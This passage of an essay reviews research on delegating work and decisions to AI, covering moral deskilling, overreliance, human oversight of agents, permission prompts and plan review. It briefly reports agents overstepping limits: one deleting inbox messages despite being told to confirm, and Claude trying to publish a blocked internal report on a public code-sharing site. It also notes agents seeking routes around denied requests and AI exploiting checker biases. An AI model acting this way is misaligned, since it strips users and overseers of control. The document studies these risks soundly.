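A 2026 paper in the *Academy of Management Review* makes a similar argument about managers. According to the University of Bath, Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues argue that managers who outsource their thinking to generative AI may lose moral insight and their understanding of context, which they develop through experience and contact with people. The researchers expect this "epistemic de-skilling" mainly when managers are short of time and use AI as a shortcut. But they think AI could improve the judgement of managers who know they will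 have to justify their decisions, because AI often explains its answers poorly and these managers would have to work out the missing reasons themselves.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who lose technical skills to machines may have more capacity to develop judgement and character. A manager who no longer spends two days fitting shifts together could spend some of that time talking to her staff. This works only if the AI fits the shifts together and she still decides who deserves a day off.

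Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disagrees with Vallor about the cause of ethical deskilling. He argues that technology is more likely to cause it by changing what institutions can do than by preventing individuals from developing the right character. If the company's software fixes the rota and nobody can change it, the employee with the sick parent will work at Christmas however perceptive the manager is. Training managers to reflect more would not help unless the company also let them swap shifts.

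The evidence for all these claims is thin. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling is mostly conceptual. The review cites one quasi-experimental classroom study, whose modest effect is consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflection. The management paper offers a model of how managers might gain or lose judgement, and the university reports no data from it. Sharma and colleagues show that some people hand over moral decisions, but do not show that this makes them worse at making such decisions.

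Moral deskilling is plausible because other skills decline without practice. But researchers would have to agree on what counts as a good moral decision before they could test how well people make them unaided. They might make more progress by testing part of the skill, such as whether managers notice facts that most people would consider relevant.

### What knowledge workers say about their own thinking

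In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them.

For each task, participants compared the effort that six kinds of thinking took with and without AI. Most said that all six took less effort with AI. They reported less effort most often for understanding and organising information (79% of the tasks to which it applied) and least often for evaluating quality (55%).

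People were less likely to report thinking critically about a task when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do it, and more likely when they were more confident in their own ability. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 0.23-point drop in the effort of evaluation, on a scale from −2 to 2.

Some participants gave practical reasons for not thinking harder. They mentioned trusting or relying on the AI in 83 of the 319 responses, and a lack of time in 44. One sales representative had to meet a daily quota "or risk losing my job". In 58 responses, participants mentioned difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, for instance because they didn't know the subject well enough.

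When describing their critical thinking, many participants said they checked the output, either against objective criteria such as whether code ran (125 people) or against other sources (114). Another 77 said they applied more subjective standards, such as whether advice would work in a real care home. Only six mentioned setting a goal before using the tool. The others may have set goals without mentioning it, but if these answers reflect what participants pay attention to, they think more about whether the AI's answer is correct than about whether they asked for the right thing.

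The survey relied on people's impressions of their own thinking, and the researchers noticed that some participants confused less effort overall with less effort spent on critical thinking. The survey did not test the quality of anyone's work or decisions. Confidence in AI may reduce critical thinking, but people may also feel confident about tasks that need little thought. The researchers don't claim to have established causation. The participants were mostly young, and all were fluent in English and used AI regularly.

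Less effort also doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement. An experienced editor can see within seconds that a paragraph needs no changes, and a person who accepts AI text unedited may have considered it carefully first.

### Making a selfish choice feel less like one's own

People may also involve an AI because they know what they want and would rather not feel responsible for it. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) tested this in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. Participants divided $10 between themselves and another person. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, and they gave away significantly less money than those who didn't.

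The researchers conclude that using the AI made people feel less bad about keeping the money. People who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it, as were those with a stronger general concern for others, who presumably feel worse about being selfish. To check that the effect came from the AI's apparent responsibility, the researchers ran a control in which an ordinary computer program did the same job.

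However, participants chose whether to use ChatGPT. Some may have already planned to keep most of the money and then looked for an excuse, in which case the AI made them feel better without changing what they did. Their general concern for others doesn't easily explain the result, because people with more concern would normally give more.

In a larger project, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) varied how people instructed the machine. In one task, participants reported the result of a die roll and could earn more by lying. According to Neuroscience News, about 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves, compared with about 75% when they wrote rules for a machine to follow and around half when they chose its training data. When they only had to set a goal for the machine, more than 84% cheated.

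Vague instructions seem to make dishonesty easier. People who write a rule for a machine have to spell out the lie, while those who only set a goal can leave the machine to reach it by lying. Outside the laboratory, a taxpayer could tell an agent to "get the biggest refund you can", and it might invent a deduction without being told to. The taxpayer may feel less guilty as a result, but the law will usually still hold them responsible for the return, including any penalty.

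These experiments involved small sums and, in the first, a recipient the participant had no relationship with. They also show that judgement can suffer even when a person hands over only the execution of a decision. Tontrup and Sprigman's participants knew what was at stake and could have sent more, but involving a machine appears to have made it easier for them to ignore what they already believed was fair.

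### An AI that speaks for a patient

Advance care planning is a hard case for keeping one's own judgement. People record which treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide, and often name a relative or friend to speak for them. The patient has to let someone else apply their values, so the practical question is who would do it most faithfully. Research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) found that human proxies misstate patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

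Researchers built ACPAgent, an AI proxy based on GPT-4o, and tested it in Singapore with 15 people aged 40 or over. Participants trained the agent on their preferences and considered whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios. These ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives disagreeing about what to do. The agent's decisions matched the participants' 86.7% of the time, or in 65 of 75 cases if everyone completed all five scenarios.

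This doesn't show that the agent is better than a human proxy. The error rate for human proxies comes from studies of other patients, and the participants had just told the agent what they wanted. The agent could also have scored well by giving the answers most people would give, such as attempting resuscitation after a treatable infection but not in the last weeks of life. A convincing test would use decisions on which people differ and check whether the agent could predict each person's choice.

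When the agent is wrong, the patient may receive a treatment they would have refused, or miss one they would have wanted. Sharma and colleagues' definition covers this case because it includes actions taken on someone's behalf. But a patient who has lost the capacity to decide can't express regret or correct the agent.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) argues that users of the agent OpenClaw keep their authority through the conditions they set before it starts work. Similarly, a woman might write in her care plan that she doesn't want resuscitation if she can no longer recognise her children, and a proxy that applies this condition carries out her judgement. But she may have no chance to correct a condition she got wrong, as an OpenClaw user can before the next task. If she develops an illness she never considered, the proxy has to guess what she would have wanted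 or leave the decision to someone else.

Participants suggested that such an agent could help people explore their preferences, defend their wishes in a family dispute, or act as a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. Helping people explore their preferences carries the least risk. If a scenario makes the woman realise she cares more about being at home than about living longer, it has improved her judgement, and she can explain this preference to her daughter while she is still well.

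An AI proxy is easiest to justify for people who, like six of the 15 participants, cannot name anyone they trust to speak for them. Their alternative may be a public guardian who has never met them, so a record of their own answers could be valuable even if the AI proxy is sometimes wrong. The final decision could still rest with a doctor. In Singapore, doctors don't have to follow a care plan or a proxy's instructions on resuscitation, but must consider the patient's best interests.

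### When deferring on values is reasonable

People already defer to others on questions of value, often sensibly. A man who is furious with his business partner may let an old friend decide whether to send an angry email. The friend knows he values loyalty and regrets what he writes in anger, so the friend's decision may reflect his values better than his own would at that moment. Sharma and colleagues also accept that children appropriately defer to their parents and that adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over themselves.

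An AI system could do the same job and is available at two in the morning, but the reasons to follow the friend's advice may not apply to the AI's. The friend knows the man, has probably met the partner, and will tell him he is wrong even if he doesn't want to hear it. An AI may know only what he types while he is angry. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the AI agreeing with the user was the most common way that conversations risked distorting beliefs.

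AI companies partly train their models on human approval, which could encourage disempowering replies. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies. Picking the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. This suggests that such training doesn't strongly reward disempowering replies, but doesn't reliably prevent them either.

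Freire and colleagues also warn that fluent language may lead users to treat a chatbot as they would a friend or a trusted expert. Whether it has the capacities they attribute to it remains an open question. The man trusts his friend because of years of good advice, but he may trust the AI mainly because it sounds understanding.

Deference also becomes dangerous when a person can no longer do without it. Some of the most dependent users in Sharma and colleagues' study asked the AI whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, users had no working support from other people, so nobody could tell them if the AI's advice was bad.

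A person can agree with an adviser's recommendation even when the adviser doesn't share their values. In an example from Park and colleagues, a parent who cares most about family is deciding whether to accept a promotion. One AI adviser recommends refusing it because being present is how the parent cares for the children. Another recommends refusing it so that the parent is free to take a bigger offer later. The parent could follow either one this time. But if they let the second adviser handle the next offer without asking for its reasons, it may accept a job that takes them away from their children.

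Some philosophers object to moral deference even when the adviser is right. Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people should aim to understand why an act is right or wrong, not only know that it is. Someone who stops eating meat only because a trusted friend says it is wrong may be doing the right thing, but can't work out whether the same reasons apply to leather shoes. The objection has more force for the woman deciding whether to cut off her brother than for someone in an emergency, or someone who knows that anger or grief is clouding their judgement. If she ends contact and he writes to explain why he missed the funeral, she won't know whether his explanation should change her mind unless she knows why she cut him off.

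## Can people supervise work they no longer do?

The translator who stopped drafting contracts still has to approve the drafts an AI system writes for her. If a draft turns a "must" into a "should", her client depends on her to notice, which may get harder the longer she goes without drafting.

People who ran automated machinery had this problem long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined it in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automated a process because they considered people unreliable, then asked the same people to watch the machine and take over if it failed. After years of only watching, a formerly experienced operator might perform like a beginner, and would have to take over just when something unusual had gone wrong. Experiments had also shown that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half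 an hour to a display on which little happens.

Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

1. The AI sometimes makes mistakes.
2. The delegator has to catch them.
3. Catching them takes skill in the task.
4. People need practice to keep a skill.
5. Delegating the task takes away the practice.

Delegating a task therefore weakens the check meant to make delegation safe. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) reach this conclusion about AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument depends on all five premises, so it fails for any task where one of them is false.

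### A better AI can make up for weaker checking

AI systems make fewer mistakes than they used to, and a delegator can do without much checking if the system is good enough. If the AI gets a share *e* of its results wrong and the delegator catches a share *c* of the errors, the share of results that do harm is

*e*(1 − *c*)

Suppose the translator's AI makes a serious mistake in 10% of contracts and she catches 80% of those mistakes. Serious mistakes then remain in 2% of contracts (10% × 20%). If a newer AI makes serious mistakes in only 2% of contracts, but she has lost the ability to catch any of them, the final rate is still 2%, despite the fivefold improvement in the AI.

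If a person who used to catch a fraction *c* of an AI's errors stops catching any, the AI's error rate has to fall by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*) for the same number of errors to get through as before. That is a twofold improvement if the person caught half of the errors, and a twentyfold one if they caught 95%. If the AI improves by more than this, fewer errors get through even without checking.

The calculation assumes that every error does the same harm. Users expect severe failures to be harder to notice, so a checker may mostly catch the trivial ones, and losing that check would do less harm than the figures suggest. An average error rate can also hide tasks the AI does badly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which consultants worked faster with AI on tasks within its abilities, but their correctness fell by 19 percentage points on a task just outside them.

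Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, imagines an AI system that carries out every specified task perfectly. Someone would still have to decide what the task was for and recognise when the goal was wrong. For example, a manager could receive a flawless plan for meeting a sales target that the company should have dropped.

### Another AI can do some of the checking

The delegator doesn't have to catch every mistake personally, because a second AI system can review the work of the first. But both systems may make the same mistake. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, two models picking one at random would match a third of the time. The errors of larger and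 more accurate models were more alike.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) paired 15 openly available models and had them judge the same claims. Both models in a pair judged 13.3% of the false claims to be true. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers cut this to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate. The errors in the readings overlapped at least as much as the errors in the answers.

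Leading models may share fewer errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of agents' work. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% in research tasks and 20.6% in coding tasks. This is consistent with the 60% figure, which covers only cases where both models are wrong. A model from a different company can therefore be a useful second check.

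Someone still has to deal with the warnings an AI checker raises. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models had most trouble detecting omissions. A model caught 31% of them when asked a general question and 79% when given a list of error types to look for, with false alarms on 20% of the sound reasoning in both cases. With a prompt aimed at omissions, it caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound reasoning. A translator who knows the law can quickly dismiss a warning about a missing clause that the law already implies, but a client who doesn't know the law may start to ignore the warnings or add clauses that the contract doesn't need.

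### When checking is easier than doing

Some results are easy to check even for people who could not produce them. Anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku follows the rules. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, so a person only has to confirm that the theorem's formal statement matches what they meant to prove. People who delegate such tasks can lose the skill of doing the work and still catch the errors.

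Computer scientists have extended this idea to "interactive proofs", in which a questioner with limited abilities can test a claim made by a far more capable party. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explores when a person could verify an AI's answer this way without seeing how the AI works. If another AI does the checking, its chance of accepting a false claim must have a known limit, whatever tactics the first AI uses. Good average performance isn't enough, because the first AI could exploit the checker's biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

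A contract has no such test. A mistranslated duty can read as smoothly as a correct one, and the translator has to compare the two wordings much as she would when drafting to spot it. Better models don't seem to make such errors easier to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether explanations from seven models helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger models and those with more training were much more accurate, but their explanations helped raters no more, and sometimes less. Rewording the explanations or adding well-judged expressions of confidence didn't help either. The study relied mainly on AI raters, with a smaller test on people.

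Supervision is hardest when a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for a decision. Bainbridge argued that the person monitoring the computer then has "an impossible task", because they have no sound basis for accepting or rejecting its decisions.

### Keeping a skill without doing all the work

People can keep a skill without using it every day, and they can practise on exercises instead of real work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews the evidence from aviation. Airline pilots who rely on automation keep their physical control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is a problem for checking work, which is mostly thinking. Long experience doesn't fully protect people from losing skills. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach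 better than total flying experience did.

Some professions therefore require practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. These rules show that people can keep practising alongside automation, but that regulators didn't expect them to practise enough unless required to. There is no similar requirement for a taxpayer who has delegated every return since 2025.

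Reviewing an AI's work may count as practice too, if the person actually checks it. Mitchell and colleagues describe agent users who approve so many requests that they stop paying attention. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that search engine users judge the pages they are shown, whereas agent users have to authorise actions partway through a long plan. The distinction is reasonable, but some of their evidence comes from users' own reports, and nobody has followed reviewers for long enough to know whether they adapt.

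Beginners have less skill to start with, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents are likely to take over the tasks through which they learn. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants. The people monitoring those plants relied on skills they had gained from years of manual work, and she expected later generations to lack those skills.

Even a well-run organisation might choose to let its skills lapse. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of one that uses an automated checker alongside its staff, pays the full cost of any errors and knows that unused skills fade. The table shows what happens when a weaker or stronger checker stops working.

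| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, human skill adds so little on an ordinary day that practice no longer seems worthwhile. Staff can rebuild most of their skill once a failure begins, but not in time to catch the first errors. Over the long run, the organisation still misses fewer errors with the strongest checker (8.8%) than with the weakest (15.0%), because the good periods outweigh the bad ones.

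These are calculations, not measurements, but they show a gap in the original argument. Delegation can weaken the human check and still reduce the total number of errors. That trade-off may be acceptable for restaurant bookings, but it is a poor one when a single missed error can kill someone, especially if errors are most common when the checker fails.

### When the AI is better than its checker

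A checker can also make results worse by replacing the AI's right answers with wrong ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

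The result depended on who was better at the task. Where people were better, combining them with the AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%.

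Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a birdwatcher who lost enough skill might start to lower the AI's score instead of raising it.

Most of those experiments used older systems, such as image classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. The results were similar. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 comparisons that included AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests that having a person approve everything is often a poor division of labour. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory, and the experiments vary so much that the averages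 are a poor guide to any particular task.

The experiments may also underestimate what people can learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2024 collection in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In a typical study, participants had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. When studies provided AI explanations but no feedback, people and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When studies provided both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 better, although the margin of error included zero. No study had randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

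People can do more than approve or reject an AI's work. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people improved with AI's help even on questions the AI could not solve alone, and attributed this partly to their skill in getting useful answers and checking them for errors. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did best because people and AI made different mistakes. According to Berger and colleagues, such gains are well documented when researchers statistically combine judgements that people and AI made independently. A doctor can add an independent judgement only if they can still reach a diagnosis without the AI.

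### The Swedish mammography trial

In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists did better with AI than without it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas.

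Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer, so AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but the difference could be due to chance. Sánchez reports that AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

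The trial is good evidence that people and AI can work well together, but it doesn't test people who have stopped doing the work, because at least one radiologist still read each scan. It had no AI-only group, so it can't show how much the radiologists added, and it didn't test how well they read scans without AI afterwards. With 44% less reading to do, they might slowly lose skill, or they might spend the time saved on difficult scans and improve. The conflicting colonoscopy studies don't settle which is more likely.

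The way an AI is set up can also affect the judgement of the people using it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 scans, half of them showing cancer. AI support reduced the share of cancers they found from 81% to 75% but raised the share of healthy women they cleared from 67% to 86%. The researchers had set the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it may have made the radiologists less suspicious than they needed to be with so many cancers in the set.

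### A simulation of long-term delegation

Di Santi and Florida simulated how delegation might affect skills over a longer period. A thousand simulated workers faced a stream of tasks that called on six skills, and they used AI always, never or about half the time. Di Santi and Florida assumed that unaided work builds skill about 48 times as fast as work with AI, and that skills decay with repeated reliance on AI. At intervals, they switched the AI off and measured what the workers could do alone.

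Simulated workers who always delegated ended up with very little skill, but their output exactly matched the AI's. In one version of the simulation, those who never delegated kept the most skill but performed 26.5% worse than the AI, while those who delegated half the time performed about 3% worse. An employer who looked only at output would choose full delegation and see no sign of the lost skill. The simulation's measure of skill decline was also close to zero for full delegation in the final stage, probably because those workers had little skill left to lose. Tests that start after most of the skill is gone could miss deskilling for the same reason.

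The simulation can't show that real people lose skills when they delegate, or how quickly, because the loss is built into its rules. Under those rules, people also learn almost nothing while using AI, although the senior patent lawyers who tried a drafting tool learned a lot. The result about output comes from another rule, under which a worker who uses AI produces what the AI produces. With that rule, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two in any of 2,640 combinations of settings. When Di Santi and Florida added a rule that allowed human skill to improve the AI's work, people and AI together did so in 46% of 1,215 runs.

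### Delegating to staff and suppliers

Managers routinely supervise accountants, engineers and lawyers whose work they could not do. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* argues that delegating to an AI agent should be judged by the same standards as delegating to people, and that these depend more on controls than on the manager's skill. Its main example is Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson hid his trading losses. Leeson effectively ran both the trading and the office that processed the trades. His managers could have made the losses much harder to hide by putting someone else in charge of that office, and they didn't need to be better traders to do that.

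The comparison holds for controls that don't depend on what the supervisor knows. A spending limit stops an agent from buying a $3,000 sofa even if the agent's owner can't tell a good sofa from a bad one. The comparison also holds for organisations, which can employ a few experts to check work that most of their managers don't understand.

But the essay's own examples show that controls don't fully replace expertise. The inquiry into Barings also found that managers had failed to understand the business they had delegated. Boeing gave suppliers so much of the work on its 787 that it struggled to see and fix problems at their source, and the programme ran nearly three years late. The essay concludes that a company should keep enough expertise to specify the work, judge its quality and replace the supplier. This is close to Bainbridge's position, except that the skill can belong to the organisation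 instead of to each supervisor.

The comparison is weaker where it depends on features of human workers. An employee can learn on the job, object to an absurd instruction or report a colleague. According to the essay, an agent is much less likely to do any of these. People also have a lifetime's practice at recognising evasion and inexperience in one another, but little practice at spotting fluent reasoning that starts from a false premise. An agent can repeat a misunderstanding thousands of times before anyone checks, and its developer can change how it behaves without telling the user.

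People who delegate their private tasks to AI also lack most of the checks that make delegating to humans safe. Yao compares reliance on AI to representative democracy, in which citizens can leave lawmaking to others because courts, journalists and opposition parties help them understand and challenge it. Professional exams and regulators similarly protect clients who can't judge an accountant's work. Someone who lets an AI agent prepare his tax return may have only the tax authority to check it, which has little reason to look for deductions he missed.

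## Ways to delegate with less risk

A taxpayer who can't judge an AI agent's work can still limit what the agent can do. He can let it read his bank statements but keep the password to his tax account, so nothing reaches the tax authority until he sends it. This limit works even if he is tired or knows no tax law, while safeguards that depend on his attention have worked less well.

### Preventing wrong actions

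The most familiar safeguard is a confirmation step, in which the agent asks for approval before it acts. Students wanted one before an agent emailed their professor. With repetition, though, people tend to stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of them. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

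An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped only six that it would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic published these results to defend its decision to replace most requests with the automatic check, and the testers were not risking anything of their own. The check targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it may allow a harmless-looking action that the user didn't want. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

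People did better in an experiment that described each action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven. But more than a third of the actions were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers faced one danger among many routine commands. Real dangers are usually rare too, so people would probably block a smaller share in everyday use.

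Most real requests are also harder to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most informative previews, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, come with the rarest kinds of request, while common requests show a single raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. Approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Many users stop reading the requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.

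Users can instead set rules in advance. Yan had another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. A "never" rule for private data would not have blocked any action the task required, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. The group felt about as much in control as everyone else. Yan recruited some of its members after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

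A rule protects people only if it makes clear what is allowed and the software enforces it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox anyway. A spending cap on a card or read-only access to a folder works even if the agent doesn't follow instructions. Tomašev and colleagues propose that access to sensitive systems should last only as long as the task. When an agent gives part of a task to another agent, it should pass on only the access needed for that part.

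Tight limits stop some legitimate work, and agents may look for a way around them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents try other routes when a user denies a request. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic check stopped it. Blocking one command may therefore achieve little if the agent can get the same result with another.

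**Undo.** Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permission for routine work that the user can easily undo, but require approval for irreversible steps. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each approval request should show whether the user can reverse the action, with a stronger warning if not. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, much as some email services briefly hold a message after the user presses "send". These proposals would reduce interruptions, but the researchers have not tested whether they reduce losses. Undo also helps only people who notice the mistake while they can still reverse it.

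### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", a rule under which a delegator hands over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until every part can be verified with an available method.

Suppose a woman wants an agent to move her family photographs to a new drive and delete the duplicates. She can verify the work more easily if it is split into steps. The agent first copies everything, and a program confirms that each copy is identical to the original. The agent then lists the suspected duplicates side by side. She marks the ones she doesn't want, and the agent deletes only those.

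The rule doesn't help her choose photographs for her mother's album, because splitting that task won't produce a test for which ones belong. She has to choose them herself. The result can also be wrong even when each part is correct, for instance if the agent copies every file perfectly from the wrong folder. Each check also takes time, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that small, predictable tasks should skip the procedure because it would take more effort than they are worth. They have not tested the rule.

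Researchers have tested a simpler, related method in which the agent writes a plan and the user reviews it before the agent acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Some participants could edit the plan, some could step in while the agent carried it out, some could do both and some could do neither.

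| Task | What went wrong | Correct results without user involvement | Correct results with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan | The plan put two actions in one step, and the agent missed a transaction | 0% | 10–13% (could edit the plan) |
| Sound plan | Some users made the plan worse | 89–95% | 75–82% (could edit the plan) |
| Choosing an itinerary | The plan was sound, but the agent often picked the wrong trip | 3–6% | 22–23% (could step in during execution) |

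Across all six tasks, user involvement did not reliably improve the results, and it took more mental effort. In the three tasks with flawed plans, most participants trusted the plans whether or not they could edit them. The itinerary task suggests that it is more useful for users to focus on the agent's choice between options than to rewrite a sensible plan.

Professionals don't necessarily read plans closely either. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without checking. The researchers then built a system that sets out a plan's assumptions and lets developers comment on each part. Sixteen developers felt more in control with it but took longer to review and revise a plan. Agents also may not follow a plan once it is approved. Felder and colleagues cite an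 analysis of nearly 17,000 runs by programming agents, which frequently departed from the plans they had received.

Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests, though some may have changed their minds about what they wanted.

### Reducing overreliance

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a question before they can accept an AI's answer. The simplest version has them commit to an answer first, which gives them something to compare the AI's answer with. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other versions, in which people had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. Taken together, the three versions reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst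 ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

A newer experiment was less successful. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, and a third did both.

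None of these groups overrelied significantly less than people who answered no questions. The abstract describes the questions about assumptions as the most effective, but they significantly outperformed only the "what if" questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who answered the questions about assumptions had lower odds of judging the work correctly than people who answered none. Participants who answered both sets of questions found them the most helpful, so users' opinions are a poor guide to what works.

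The two experiments may have had different results because people who answer first form an independent view, while people who answer questions about an AI's plan are still thinking within the AI's framing. The tasks also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

**Displayed uncertainty.** An AI system can also warn people when it is likely to be wrong. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI system. When it used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", they agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Such warnings are useful only if they appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. People must also know what to do with a warning, and a patient who learns that an answer is doubtful may not have a better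 one. Research on displayed confidence cited by He and colleagues found that better-calibrated trust was not enough to improve decisions.

Explaining an AI's recommendations doesn't always reduce overreliance. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations could reduce overreliance in maze puzzles if they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. A useful explanation of a lease would therefore point to the clause that sets the notice period, so that the tenant can check it. Citations don't always prevent overreliance either, since the dermatologists in an earlier experiment gave up correct answers after reading sources that seemed to support the AI.

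### Maintaining skills

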